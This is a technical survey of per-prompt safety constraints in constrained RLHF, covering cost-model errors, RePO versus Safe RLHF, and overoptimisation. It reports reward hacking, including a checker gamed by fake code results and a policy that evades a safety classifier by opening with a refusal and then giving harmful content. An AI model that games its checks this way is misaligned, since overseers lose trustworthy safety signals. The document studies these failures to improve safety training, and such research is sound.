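# Cost-Model Error and Infeasible Prompts under Per-Prompt Safety Constraints

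## Per-prompt safety limits and the learned cost model

Constrained safety fine-tuning trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a separate measure of harm under a limit. The limit most commonly applies to an average over many requests. A per-prompt safety constraint is stricter because it applies to each request separately. The measure of harm usually comes from a second neural network, the cost model, which learns from human judgements and gets some responses wrong. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel under an average limit, but under a per-prompt limit a single mistake can let a harmful answer through or leave the model with no permitted answer.

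The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of fitting a language model to people's preferences. A prompt, $x$, is the text a user sends, and a response, $y$, is the text the model returns. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model under training, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt; $\theta$ are its adjustable weights. Training starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model after training to imitate example answers. A reward model, $R(x,y)$, scores how helpful a response is, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable.

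A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised too strongly against it can produce high-scoring text that means little. Training therefore subtracts a KL penalty from the reward to discourage the policy $\pi_\theta$ from drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe the penalty partly as a guard against over-optimising a reward model that may be inaccurate.

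### The Safe RLHF objective

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to judge the two qualities separately and trained a separate model on each set of judgements. Their cost model, $C(x,y)$, gives higher scores to more harmful responses. They trained it on safe/unsafe labels as well as comparisons, so that unsafe responses score above zero and safe ones below.

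The goal they began with was strict: maximise reward while every response to every prompt costs at most zero. They judged that reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this and put a limit on the average in its place. With the KL penalty written out, the problem becomes

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le -d .$$

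Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and the policy's responses to them. The second half is the expected-cost constraint, whose threshold, $-d$, was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two.

The training procedure enforces the limit through a multiplier, $\lambda$, which is the weight on harm in the quantity that training maximises, roughly reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Suppose a response would gain 3 points of reward over a refusal and add 1 point of cost. At $\lambda = 2$ the response scores 1 point higher than the refusal, and at $\lambda = 4$ it scores 1 point lower. The procedure raises $\lambda$ while a moving average of the cost scores is above the threshold and lowers it while the average is below. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below,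 or 5 and above, favoured one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

In their experiments, training with the average limit reduced the share of evaluation-set responses that human annotators judged harmful from 53.08% for the starting model to 2.45% after three rounds. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this formulation as the standard constrained problem and takes its harm scores from a cost model that Dai and colleagues released. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the same trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the base model's weights.

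### What an average leaves out

Peng and colleagues give a counterexample with two prompts, where the model's responses have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. The very safe response to one person offsets the harmful response to another, which they call "safety compensation." A stricter limit does not remove the problem. The threshold of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds would reject this pair but accept one with costs of −12 and +5.

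The effect also appears in trained models. Peng and colleagues took a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and trained it further under the expected-cost constraint. Its safety did not improve, as the mechanism predicts, because the multiplier does not rise when the average cost already satisfies the constraint. In their main comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Safe RLHF reached an average cost of −12.50, far below zero, but about 9% of its responses still scored as unsafe. For a smaller model, Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was −6.92 and about 23% of responses scored as unsafe.

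In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) report a model that met its limit by an even smaller margin. Over five responses to each of 2,000 prompts, the model they judged best under a limit of zero had an average cost of −0.58 ± 16.70. If the second number is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, close to half of those responses lie above zero. All of these shares come from learned cost models, so they count responses scored as unsafe, which may differ from the responses that are actually unsafe.

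Some later methods strengthen the limit but still pool the prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets the expected-cost limit. Safe RLHF lacks this guarantee. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that the expected cost is a single statistic that does not capture rare, severe outcomes. They compare the whole distribution of costs with the reference model's and push for lower costs across it, including the high-cost tail. But that distribution mixes costs from all prompts, so it can improve overall while the answers to one prompt get worse.

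*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) directly compares average and per-prompt limits. Its average constraint has one multiplier for the entire data set, while its pointwise constraint has one for each training example, so the penalty for a violation can rise on a hard prompt without rising on easy ones. After safety training with the pointwise version, a learned cost model scored 96% of responses as harmless. Two settings of the average version reached 53% and 78%, the second with a very wide spread between runs. At a 100% refusal rate on unsafe prompts, the pointwise model lost 5% on a helpfulness benchmark, compared with 9% for the alternatives. In a separate experiment on ranking search passages, large violations remained even after the average limit was tightened.

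This is good evidence for enforcing limits prompt by prompt, though it leaves most questions about learned costs open. The study's safety constraint sets a minimum probability of refusal on each prompt labelled unsafe and a maximum on each prompt labelled safe. That probability can be computed from the language model itself. The study used a cost model only for evaluation, so the cost model's errors did not affect the constraint.

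### Two readings of a per-prompt constraint

"The limit must hold for each prompt" can mean two things once a model gives different responses to the same prompt. On the looser reading, the average cost at each prompt must pass:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le 0\quad\text{for every prompt } x .$$

On the stricter reading, every sampled response must pass:

$$C(x,y)\le 0\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x).$$

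Dai and colleagues started from the stricter version and gave it up. Peng and colleagues call a model that satisfies it "critically safe", and their training method, RePO, aims to produce such a model. Satisfying the stricter version implies satisfying the looser per-prompt version, which in turn implies satisfying the expected-cost constraint with a threshold of zero. Neither converse holds.

The looser reading stops a low cost on one prompt from offsetting a high cost on another, but costs can still offset each other within a prompt. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request two-thirds of the time, at a cost of −10, and complies the rest of the time, at a cost of +15. Its average cost on that prompt is about −1.7, which meets the limit, but a user who sends the request three times has a 70% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once. The two readings agree only where the model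 has a single response to each prompt, as in the −10 and +5 example.

The readings also differ in what a trainer can check. Estimating an average at one prompt takes several responses to that prompt. Dai and colleagues, who needed only an average over the whole data set, drew two per prompt. The strict reading lets a trainer test each response on its own, but no finite sample can establish that every response meets the limit. A language model typically gives some probability to almost any string of text, so the constraint covers a practically endless set of responses, and in practice a trainer can check only those that have been sampled. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) says that earlier work fell back on the expectation because the strict constraint would require the cost of every possible response to stay below zero.

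### Prompt offset and response-level error

Both readings use the score $C(x,y)$, whereas the thing worth limiting is the true cost, $C^*(x,y)$: the harm that careful human judgement would assign to the response. The theory in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* likewise assumes an unknown cost function behind people's comparisons, and the trained cost model is an estimate of it. The gap between the two splits usefully into two parts:

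$$C(x,y)=C^*(x,y)+b(x)+e(x,y).$$

The prompt offset, $b(x)$, shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. The response-level error, $e(x,y)$, is the remaining error in each response's score. Defining $b(x)$ as the average gap between score and true cost over the reference model's responses to $x$ makes the split unique, and $e(x,y)$ then averages zero over those responses.

Suppose a prompt has three available responses: a refusal with a true cost of −6, a careful partial answer at −2 and a harmful answer at +3. An offset of +7 turns these into scores of 1, 5 and 10. The order of the responses and the differences between them are still correct, but the prompt looks infeasible, meaning that no available response meets the threshold, although two of the three are harmless. An offset of −4 gives −10, −6 and −1, so the harmful answer also passes. Neither mistake would show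 up in a ranking of the responses to this prompt. Offsets matter less under the expected-cost constraint, where positive and negative ones can cancel across prompts, than under a per-prompt limit, where each offset has its full effect.

Response-level error can let a harmful answer pass even with no offset. If the harmful answer at +3 has an error of −5, it scores −2 and passes. These errors average zero over the reference model's responses, but training changes which responses the policy gives, so a policy can exploit a cost model that is right on average. If the harmful answer also earns a high reward, optimisation makes it more likely, and the policy's responses come to include more underestimated harm than the reference model's did.

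At the threshold, both kinds of error lead to the same two mistakes. A false acceptance is a harmful response that the cost model scores as safe, and a false rejection is a harmless response that it scores as unsafe.

| | True cost at or below the threshold | True cost above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Score at or below the threshold** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance: a harmful response counts as safe |
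| **Score above the threshold** | False rejection: a harmless response counts as unsafe | Correct rejection |

For a given prompt, the top row is the accepted set, which contains all the responses that the cost model scores as safe. A strict constraint limits the policy to this set, including any false acceptances (unsafe responses that the cost model scores as safe).

The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds matched the annotators' safe/unsafe labels 85.83% of the time, so it disagreed with them on about one response in seven. This figure doesn't show how many errors were false acceptances and how many were false rejections, or how the errors were distributed across prompts. If they were all false rejections, most prompts would still have plenty of acceptable answers if the errors were spread evenly, but large offsets that concentrated them on one prompt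 in seven could leave those prompts with none.

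## What a strict threshold does with a wrong score

A limit on every response takes no account of how far below the threshold a response scores. The usual way to write this is the rectified cost, $\{C(x,y)\}^+=\max\{C(x,y),0\}$, which equals the score when the score is positive and zero otherwise. Rectified costs are never negative, so their average is zero only if every response scores at or below zero. Peng and colleagues use this to turn a limit on every response into a condition on a single average, which reinforcement learning can handle:

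$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\{C(x,y)\}^+\big]=0 .$$

For the earlier pair of responses with costs of −10 and +5, the mean rectified cost is 2.5, and making the first response safer cannot lower it. Rectification therefore stops one prompt from compensating for another, but it also stops the cost model's errors from cancelling.

### Noise near the threshold

Suppose a response has a true cost $\mu$, and the cost model's score is $\mu+\sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal error and $\sigma$ sets its size. The score is positive when $Z>-\mu/\sigma$, so only that range contributes to the mean rectified cost:

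$$\mathbb{E}\big[\{\mu+\sigma Z\}^+\big]=\int_{-\mu/\sigma}^{\infty}(\mu+\sigma z)\,\varphi(z)\,dz=\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $t$, and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that $Z$ falls below $t$. The first term is the true cost times the probability of a positive score. The second term arises because only errors that push the score above zero count.

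The cost model flags a safe response with $\mu=-1$ and $\sigma=1$ as unsafe with probability $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%. The mean rectified cost is $-0.159+0.242=0.083$, although the true violation is zero. The table gives the same calculation for other true costs, with $\sigma=1$.

| True cost $\mu$ | Probability of a score above zero | Mean rectified score | True rectified cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0 |
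| −2 | 2.3% | 0.008 | 0 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 0.083 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.399 | 0 |
| +1 | 84.1% | 1.083 | 1 |

The inflation is greatest at the threshold and almost disappears three standard deviations below it. It grows quickly as the errors get larger. If $\sigma$ doubles to 2 while $\mu$ stays at −1, the cost model flags the response 31% of the time and the apparent violation rises nearly fivefold, to 0.396.

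The same errors affect an average limit much less. Take ten prompts, each with a response whose true cost is −1, and let the errors be independent with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the ten scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.32, so it exceeds zero less than 0.1% of the time. The probability that at least one of the ten scores exceeds zero is $1-0.841^{10}$, or about 82%. As the number of prompts grows, the average score approaches −1, while a false alarm on at least one prompt becomes almost certain. Averaging the rectified scores doesn't solve the problem, because their mean approaches 0.083 instead of zero.

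In the last row of the table, a harmful response has a mean rectified score slightly above its true cost, but 15.9% of such responses score below zero and incur no penalty. A policy can learn during training to give those responses more often, so the higher mean is little evidence that noise will make the trained policy more cautious under a strict limit.

### Errors that repeat

The formula averages over many draws of the error, but a trained cost model makes the same error every time it scores a given response. In RePO, Peng and colleagues' method based on the rectified cost, the cost model is frozen, so its weights do not change while the policy trains. If it gives a harmless response a score of +0.5, it will do so every time, and scoring the response again adds no information. The bell curve describes how errors vary from one response to another.

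Drawing several different responses to a prompt is more useful, but it averages out only the response-level error, not the prompt offset. If the ten responses with a true cost of −1 all answered one prompt, and the error came entirely from the offset, the cost model would flag all ten 15.9% of the time and none otherwise. False alarms would affect fewer prompts, but each would remove every acceptable answer to its prompt.

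Errors by automatic checkers in other fields also cluster this way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs and language models that grade responses during training, mostly in mathematics and code. In one of those studies, a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 would mean unrelated failures. Some of that correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problems.

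The survey also gives a simple rule for truly random errors. If a checker gives only a pass or a fail, these errors multiply the learning signal by $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the rate of false acceptances and $\rho^-$ the rate of false rejections. If every response lay one standard deviation from the threshold, both rates would be 15.9% and $J$ would be 0.68, so training would be slower but still go in the right direction. The rule does not guarantee that training will succeed. In one experiment the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after the rewards for 40% of questions were randomly reversed, compared with 75.85% without reversals, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

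Errors that depend on the response can do more damage than their rate suggests. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on decimal sums using a checker whose mistakes they controlled. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. Wrongly rejecting correct answers that contained a certain formatting symbol also mostly slowed it, because the models learned to avoid the symbol. False acceptances had more varied effects. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below what error-free training achieved. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models learned to write code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

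This suggests that false acceptances deserve more concern than false rejections, though decimal sums with pass/fail grades are quite different from safety training with graded costs. The reassuring result on false rejections may also be less likely to transfer, because a model can write the same sum without the symbol that triggers the rejection, but it cannot remove a large prompt offset by rewording its response.

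### How RePO uses the scores

Each training step in RePO goes as follows:

1. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, and the frozen reward and cost models score each response.
2. RePO splits the batch into accepted responses, with $C(x,y)\le 0$, and rejected ones.
3. It trains the policy on the accepted responses using reward alone.
4. It trains the policy on the rejected responses using reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, all divided by $1+\lambda$ to keep the two groups on a similar scale.
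5. It raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the average rectified cost of the batch, up to a cap:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\min\big\{\lambda_{\max},\;\lambda_t+\alpha_t\,\overline{V}_t\big\}.$$

Here $\overline{V}_t$ is the average rectified cost of the batch, $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the cap. This multiplier is a running total of apparent violations, so it never falls, unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, which falls when the average cost is low enough. Peng and colleagues point out that the standard theory of multipliers may not apply here, because it assumes that some policy can bring the constrained cost strictly below its limit. In the rectified form no policy can, since the limit is zero and the average rectified cost cannot be negative.

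Peng and colleagues argue that once every response is safe, the size of $\lambda$ makes no difference to the best policy because nothing is left to penalise. That holds if the cost model labels every safe response as safe. With noisy scores, some safe responses are always placed in the rejected group, and $\lambda$ keeps rising. In the example with a true cost of −1 and an error of 1, each step adds an average of 0.083 times the step size to $\lambda$. With the Alpaca-7B settings, which use a step size of 0.1, $\lambda$ would rise from its minimum of 1 to its cap of 15 in about 1,700 steps, even if no response were harmful. Prompts with no accepted response would raise it faster, and the cap then limits the weight of an apparent violation.

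*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also penalises only scores above the threshold but holds $\lambda$ fixed, so false rejections cannot raise it. The method still applies no penalty to a false acceptance.

In practice, RePO also departs from its theory by training the policy on advantages instead of raw scores, which matters for small errors. Two additional networks, called critics, predict the reward and cost that the policy usually gets, and the advantage is the difference between the actual score and this prediction. A response can cost less than the critic predicted and still be unsafe, so Peng and colleagues could not simply rectify the advantage. Instead, they split the batch by raw score and used the full cost advantage for the rejected group.

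This makes the threshold more abrupt than it would be under the rectified cost alone. In theory, a score of +0.1 is a violation of only 0.1, but the algorithm moves the response into the rejected group, and if the critic predicted a cost of −3, the response's cost advantage is 3.1. At a score of −0.1, the same response would have no cost term. An error of 0.2 in the score is therefore enough to change how training treats the response.

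### A false acceptance and a false rejection in training

In the earlier example, the true costs were −6 for a refusal, −2 for a careful partial answer and +3 for a harmful answer. Suppose the partial answer has a reward of 3 and the harmful answer a reward of 6, the critics predict a reward of 2.5 and a cost of −3, and $\lambda$ has reached its cap of 15. For Alpaca-7B, RePO multiplies reward advantages by 0.1 and cost advantages by 1. If we treat each response as a whole and ignore the KL penalty and the limit on the size of each update, a response becomes more likely when its training signal is positive and less likely when it is negative.

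Suppose the cost model underestimates the harmful answer by 5, so that it scores −2. RePO accepts it and trains on reward alone. The signal is $0.1\times(6-2.5)=+0.35$, which makes the harmful answer more likely. With the correct score of +3, the signal would have been

$$\frac{0.1\times(6-2.5)-15\times\big(3-(-3)\big)}{16}\approx-5.6 .$$

The false acceptance adds nothing to the multiplier $\lambda$, even though the answer is harmful. The cost critic also learns from the wrong score. Because the cost model is frozen, it gives the harmful answer the same favourable score each time, and the answer appears more often as training makes it more likely. The push toward this answer weakens only as the reward critic's prediction rises to match the higher reward.

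Now suppose instead that the cost model overestimates the partial answer by 2.5, so that it scores +0.5. The correct score would have given a signal of $0.1\times(3-2.5)=+0.05$, a slight push towards the answer. RePO rejects it, and the signal becomes

$$\frac{0.1\times(3-2.5)-15\times\big(0.5-(-3)\big)}{16}\approx-3.3 .$$

The policy moves away from a harmless, useful answer, probably towards the refusal. If $\lambda$ is still below its cap, this one mistake in a batch of 128 responses raises it by only about 0.0004, but the increase is permanent and applies to every other prompt.

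RePO can, however, make a response more likely even when the threshold rejects it. If the policy's usual answers to the prompt score around +5, the critic predicts a cost of +5. The partial answer scores much better than that, so its signal is about +4.2 and its probability rises. As the policy's answers improve, the critic's predicted cost falls, and RePO eventually makes the partial answer less likely. False rejections therefore do the most harm where the policy already has an answer with a much lower score, such as a refusal.

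Some of this damage comes from the hard cut-off. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compares two ways of training on the same safety judge, a model that estimates the probability that a response is safe. On a Qwen model, using the probability itself as the reward reduced the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, to about a fifth of its starting value. Converting the probability to pass or fail weakened the effect. RePO keeps more information than a pass/fail grade because it still distinguishes between costs among rejected responses. It discards those differences among accepted responses, so a response that barely passes is treated the same as a plain refusal.

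The probability reward also reduced general helpfulness, as measured by AlpacaEval. All 15 versions of a Llama model trained with it lost to the original model until the training objective included a separate term for helpfulness.

### Results on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B

Peng and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint in October 2024, revised it in February 2025, and published it at NeurIPS 2025. The claims in the NeurIPS abstract are essentially the same as those in the revised preprint. The numbers below come from the preprint.

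They trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset compiled by Dai and colleagues, using that group's reward and cost models. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs for helpfulness and safety in turn. They then used the training cost model to score responses to the whole PKU-SafeRLHF test set. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rated responses to a different mix of prompts, and those rated above 5 out of 10 counted as safe.

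| Starting model | Training | Change in average reward | Safe by cost model, full test set | Safe by GPT-4o, all its prompts | Safe by GPT-4o, 100 prompts from the same test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 43.99% | 23.74% | 48.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.58% | 51.16% | 81.0% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.72% | 59.50% | 69.0% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | 96.08% | 72.03% | 94.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 41.59% | 21.98% | 37.0% |
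| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.74% | 45.91% | 73.0% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.73% | 24.95% | 35.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | 91.46% | 68.60% | 86.0% |

Both judges rate RePO safest overall on both models, and its average reward did not fall. The training logs also show fewer unsafe responses with RePO on prompts where Alpaca-7B already met the average limit. At the end of training, about a third of each Safe RLHF batch on these prompts still scored as unsafe, compared with only a few responses per batch of 128 for RePO.

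Peng and colleagues treat their comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification, the main difference between the two algorithms. The results are good evidence that RePO works better as a whole, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from rectification, because the experiment didn't isolate it. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF model was one that Dai and colleagues had already trained and released. For Llama3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained both models themselves but used a learning rate for RePO's policy that was two and a half times as high as Safe RLHF's.

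GPT-4o's direct comparisons are also less one-sided than the safety rates. On the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, it preferred RePO's answers 63% of the time and Safe RLHF's 18% of the time for Alpaca-7B, but for Llama3.2-3B it preferred each 42% of the time. The instructions for these comparisons put harmlessness first but also covered helpfulness and detail.

### The gap between the two judges

For Alpaca-7B trained with RePO, the safe rate is 96.08% by the cost model and 72.03% by GPT-4o. The untrained model had a similar gap, 43.99% against 23.74%, before any optimisation against the cost model, so the gap after training doesn't by itself show that training exploited false acceptances.

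Most of the gap comes from the difference in prompts. GPT-4o judged responses to 100 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set and 418 from four other sets, which cover physical hazards, hateful speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. On the 100 prompts from the shared source, it rated 94.0% of RePO's responses safe, close to the cost model's 96.08%. On the other 418, it rated about 67% safe, and the rate was lowest on the physical-hazard prompts, at 49.0%. RePO also lost its lead on one set, the 40 controversial prompts, where GPT-4o rated 67.5% of its responses safe, compared with 80.5% of SACPO's.

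The results on the shared prompts give little evidence that training against the cost model inflated RePO's score. RePO's difference of two percentage points is well within sampling error for 100 prompts. SACPO shows larger differences, 12 points on Alpaca-7B and 19 on Llama3.2-3B, although it trains on preference pairs and does not optimise the cost model's scores. If exploitation of the cost model were the main reason for the disagreement, RePO and Safe RLHF should show the larger differences.

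Peng and colleagues did not run the cost model on the other four sets because they thought it might be inaccurate on such prompts. The cause of a harmful answer there is therefore unclear. The cost model might have accepted the answer, which would mean a better cost model is needed. It might instead have flagged the answer correctly, and training on a broader range of prompts, including similar ones, might have taught the policy to avoid it.

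The two judges can also flag responses at similar overall rates but disagree about which ones are harmful. If the cost model flagged about 4 of the 100 shared responses and GPT-4o flagged 6, then between 2 and 6 of them were false acceptances by GPT-4o's standard. If there were 6, the cost model had scored every harmful response that remained after training as safe. Determining the actual number would require both judges' verdicts on the same responses, and preferably human labels too, since GPT-4o also makes mistakes.

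## How optimisation exploits the cost model

In the RePO example, training made a falsely accepted answer more common because it earned a high reward. More generally, when training or selection optimises a learned score hard enough, the score can keep improving while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. This is called overoptimisation. Most measurements of it concern reward models, and only a few recent ones concern safety models.

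### Overoptimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human labels were too expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

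Let $u$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score $G$ followed

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(u)=u\,(a-cu),\qquad G_{\text{RL}}(u)=u\,(a-c\log u),$$

where each method has its own constants $a$ and $c$. The constant $a$ describes the early gain and $c$ the damage from the proxy's errors. Under best-of-n the gold score peaks at $u=a/2c$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both led to better gold scores.

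Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data. If the proxy learned from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a divergence $K$ from its starting point, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(pM)\}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log(pM)$, further optimisation can gain little and may exploit the proxy's errors. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because $M$ enters through a logarithm, adding data helps little. With $p=1$, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the largest possible gain by only about 11%.

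The KL penalty may also protect less than expected from its place in the training objective. When Gao and colleagues strengthened it, training stopped at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence did not improve, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Overoptimisation also affects direct alignment methods, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also describes how often GPT-4 preferred these methods' answers.

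An imperfect score does not always produce a rise and fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward then rises steadily with the proxy score, at a rate of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})} .$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent improvement is real, so optimisation wastes effort on noise but does no net harm. Uniform noise therefore cannot fully explain why the gold score fell in the experiments. The errors may have been larger on some kinds of response than on others.

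*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler case, in which an error adds the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt. This doesn't change how the responses rank, so in a reward model the error doesn't affect which one best-of-n sampling picks, but in a cost model it can.

Where errors favour particular features, the damage can be quick. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning whose measured reward rose while its answers got worse. On 320 held-out examples, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right. The answers also became longer, with more citations and more legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% by step 45 of 476. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to optimisation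 moving towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where surface features dominate the evaluator's score.

### When a safety model is the target

*Jev-as-a-Reward* tests for this directly, because its training target is a safety judge, a commercial model named Jev. Two reference models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, also scored the responses during training but did not influence it. The paper uses their scores to track "passed harm", the share of responses to harmful prompts that a reference model rated harmful but the judge accepted with at least 93% confidence. The judge's own uncertainty would not reveal these false acceptances.

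The table compares the first 50 training steps of Llama-3.1-8B with steps 150–299, with two runs for each kind of reward. The last two rows use WildGuard, an open safety classifier, instead of Jev, with a confidence limit of 99%.

| Reward on harmful prompts | All harm, by Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, by Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
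| Jev's probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev's pass/fail verdict, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Jev's pass/fail verdict, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
| WildGuard's probability, run 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| WildGuard's probability, run 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

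When Jev's probability was the reward, the harm that Jev passed fell during training, and by Qwen3Guard's count it fell in all 11 runs of this type. It usually fell more slowly than the harm that Jev caught. In run 1, the share of the remaining harm that Jev confidently accepted rose from 14% to 18%. This share rose because training removed proportionally less of the harm that Jev missed, not because it drove the policy to produce more of it.

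With the pass/fail reward, however, passed harm rose in both runs according to both reference models, and the increases in Qwen3Guard's count were statistically significant. Like RePO's threshold, the pass/fail reward ignores differences among accepted responses. It also left most harmful prompts without a learning signal, because all eight responses in a group got the same reward in 92% of the groups for these prompts. Training did not reward helpfulness on harmful prompts, so the penalty for refusing other prompts probably pushed the model towards harmful answers.

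WildGuard provides an example of what an exploited error can look like. Most of the responses behind the rise in gpt-oss's count began with a refusal but then supplied the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so an evaluation that relied on it alone would have missed the problem.

These numbers are small and come from automated judges, and people may find less harm. Two annotators labelled 200 responses from two runs trained on Jev's probability. Of the 60 responses that Jev had confidently accepted and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13.3% received a final label of harmful, and the annotators often disagreed. Nobody labelled responses from the pass/fail or WildGuard runs. The results are therefore stronger evidence against hard cut-offs than for any particular rate of exploitation.

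A second measurement comes from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, which selects the best of several responses by reward minus $\lambda$ times a cost model's score. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a separate cost model rated the selected responses as much less harmful when $\lambda$ rose from 0 to its calibrated value of 0.6, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed. The paper attributes this difference to GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. That explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the two cost models shared errors and part of the improvement existed only in their scores. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations without human labels.

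### Why pressure gathers just below the threshold

The same study proves that if a limit on average cost forces the policy to give up any reward, the best policy has an average cost exactly at the limit. A policy below the limit could gain reward by letting its average cost rise.

A strict per-prompt limit creates similar pressure on individual responses. For the usual objective of reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the best policy under a strict limit is

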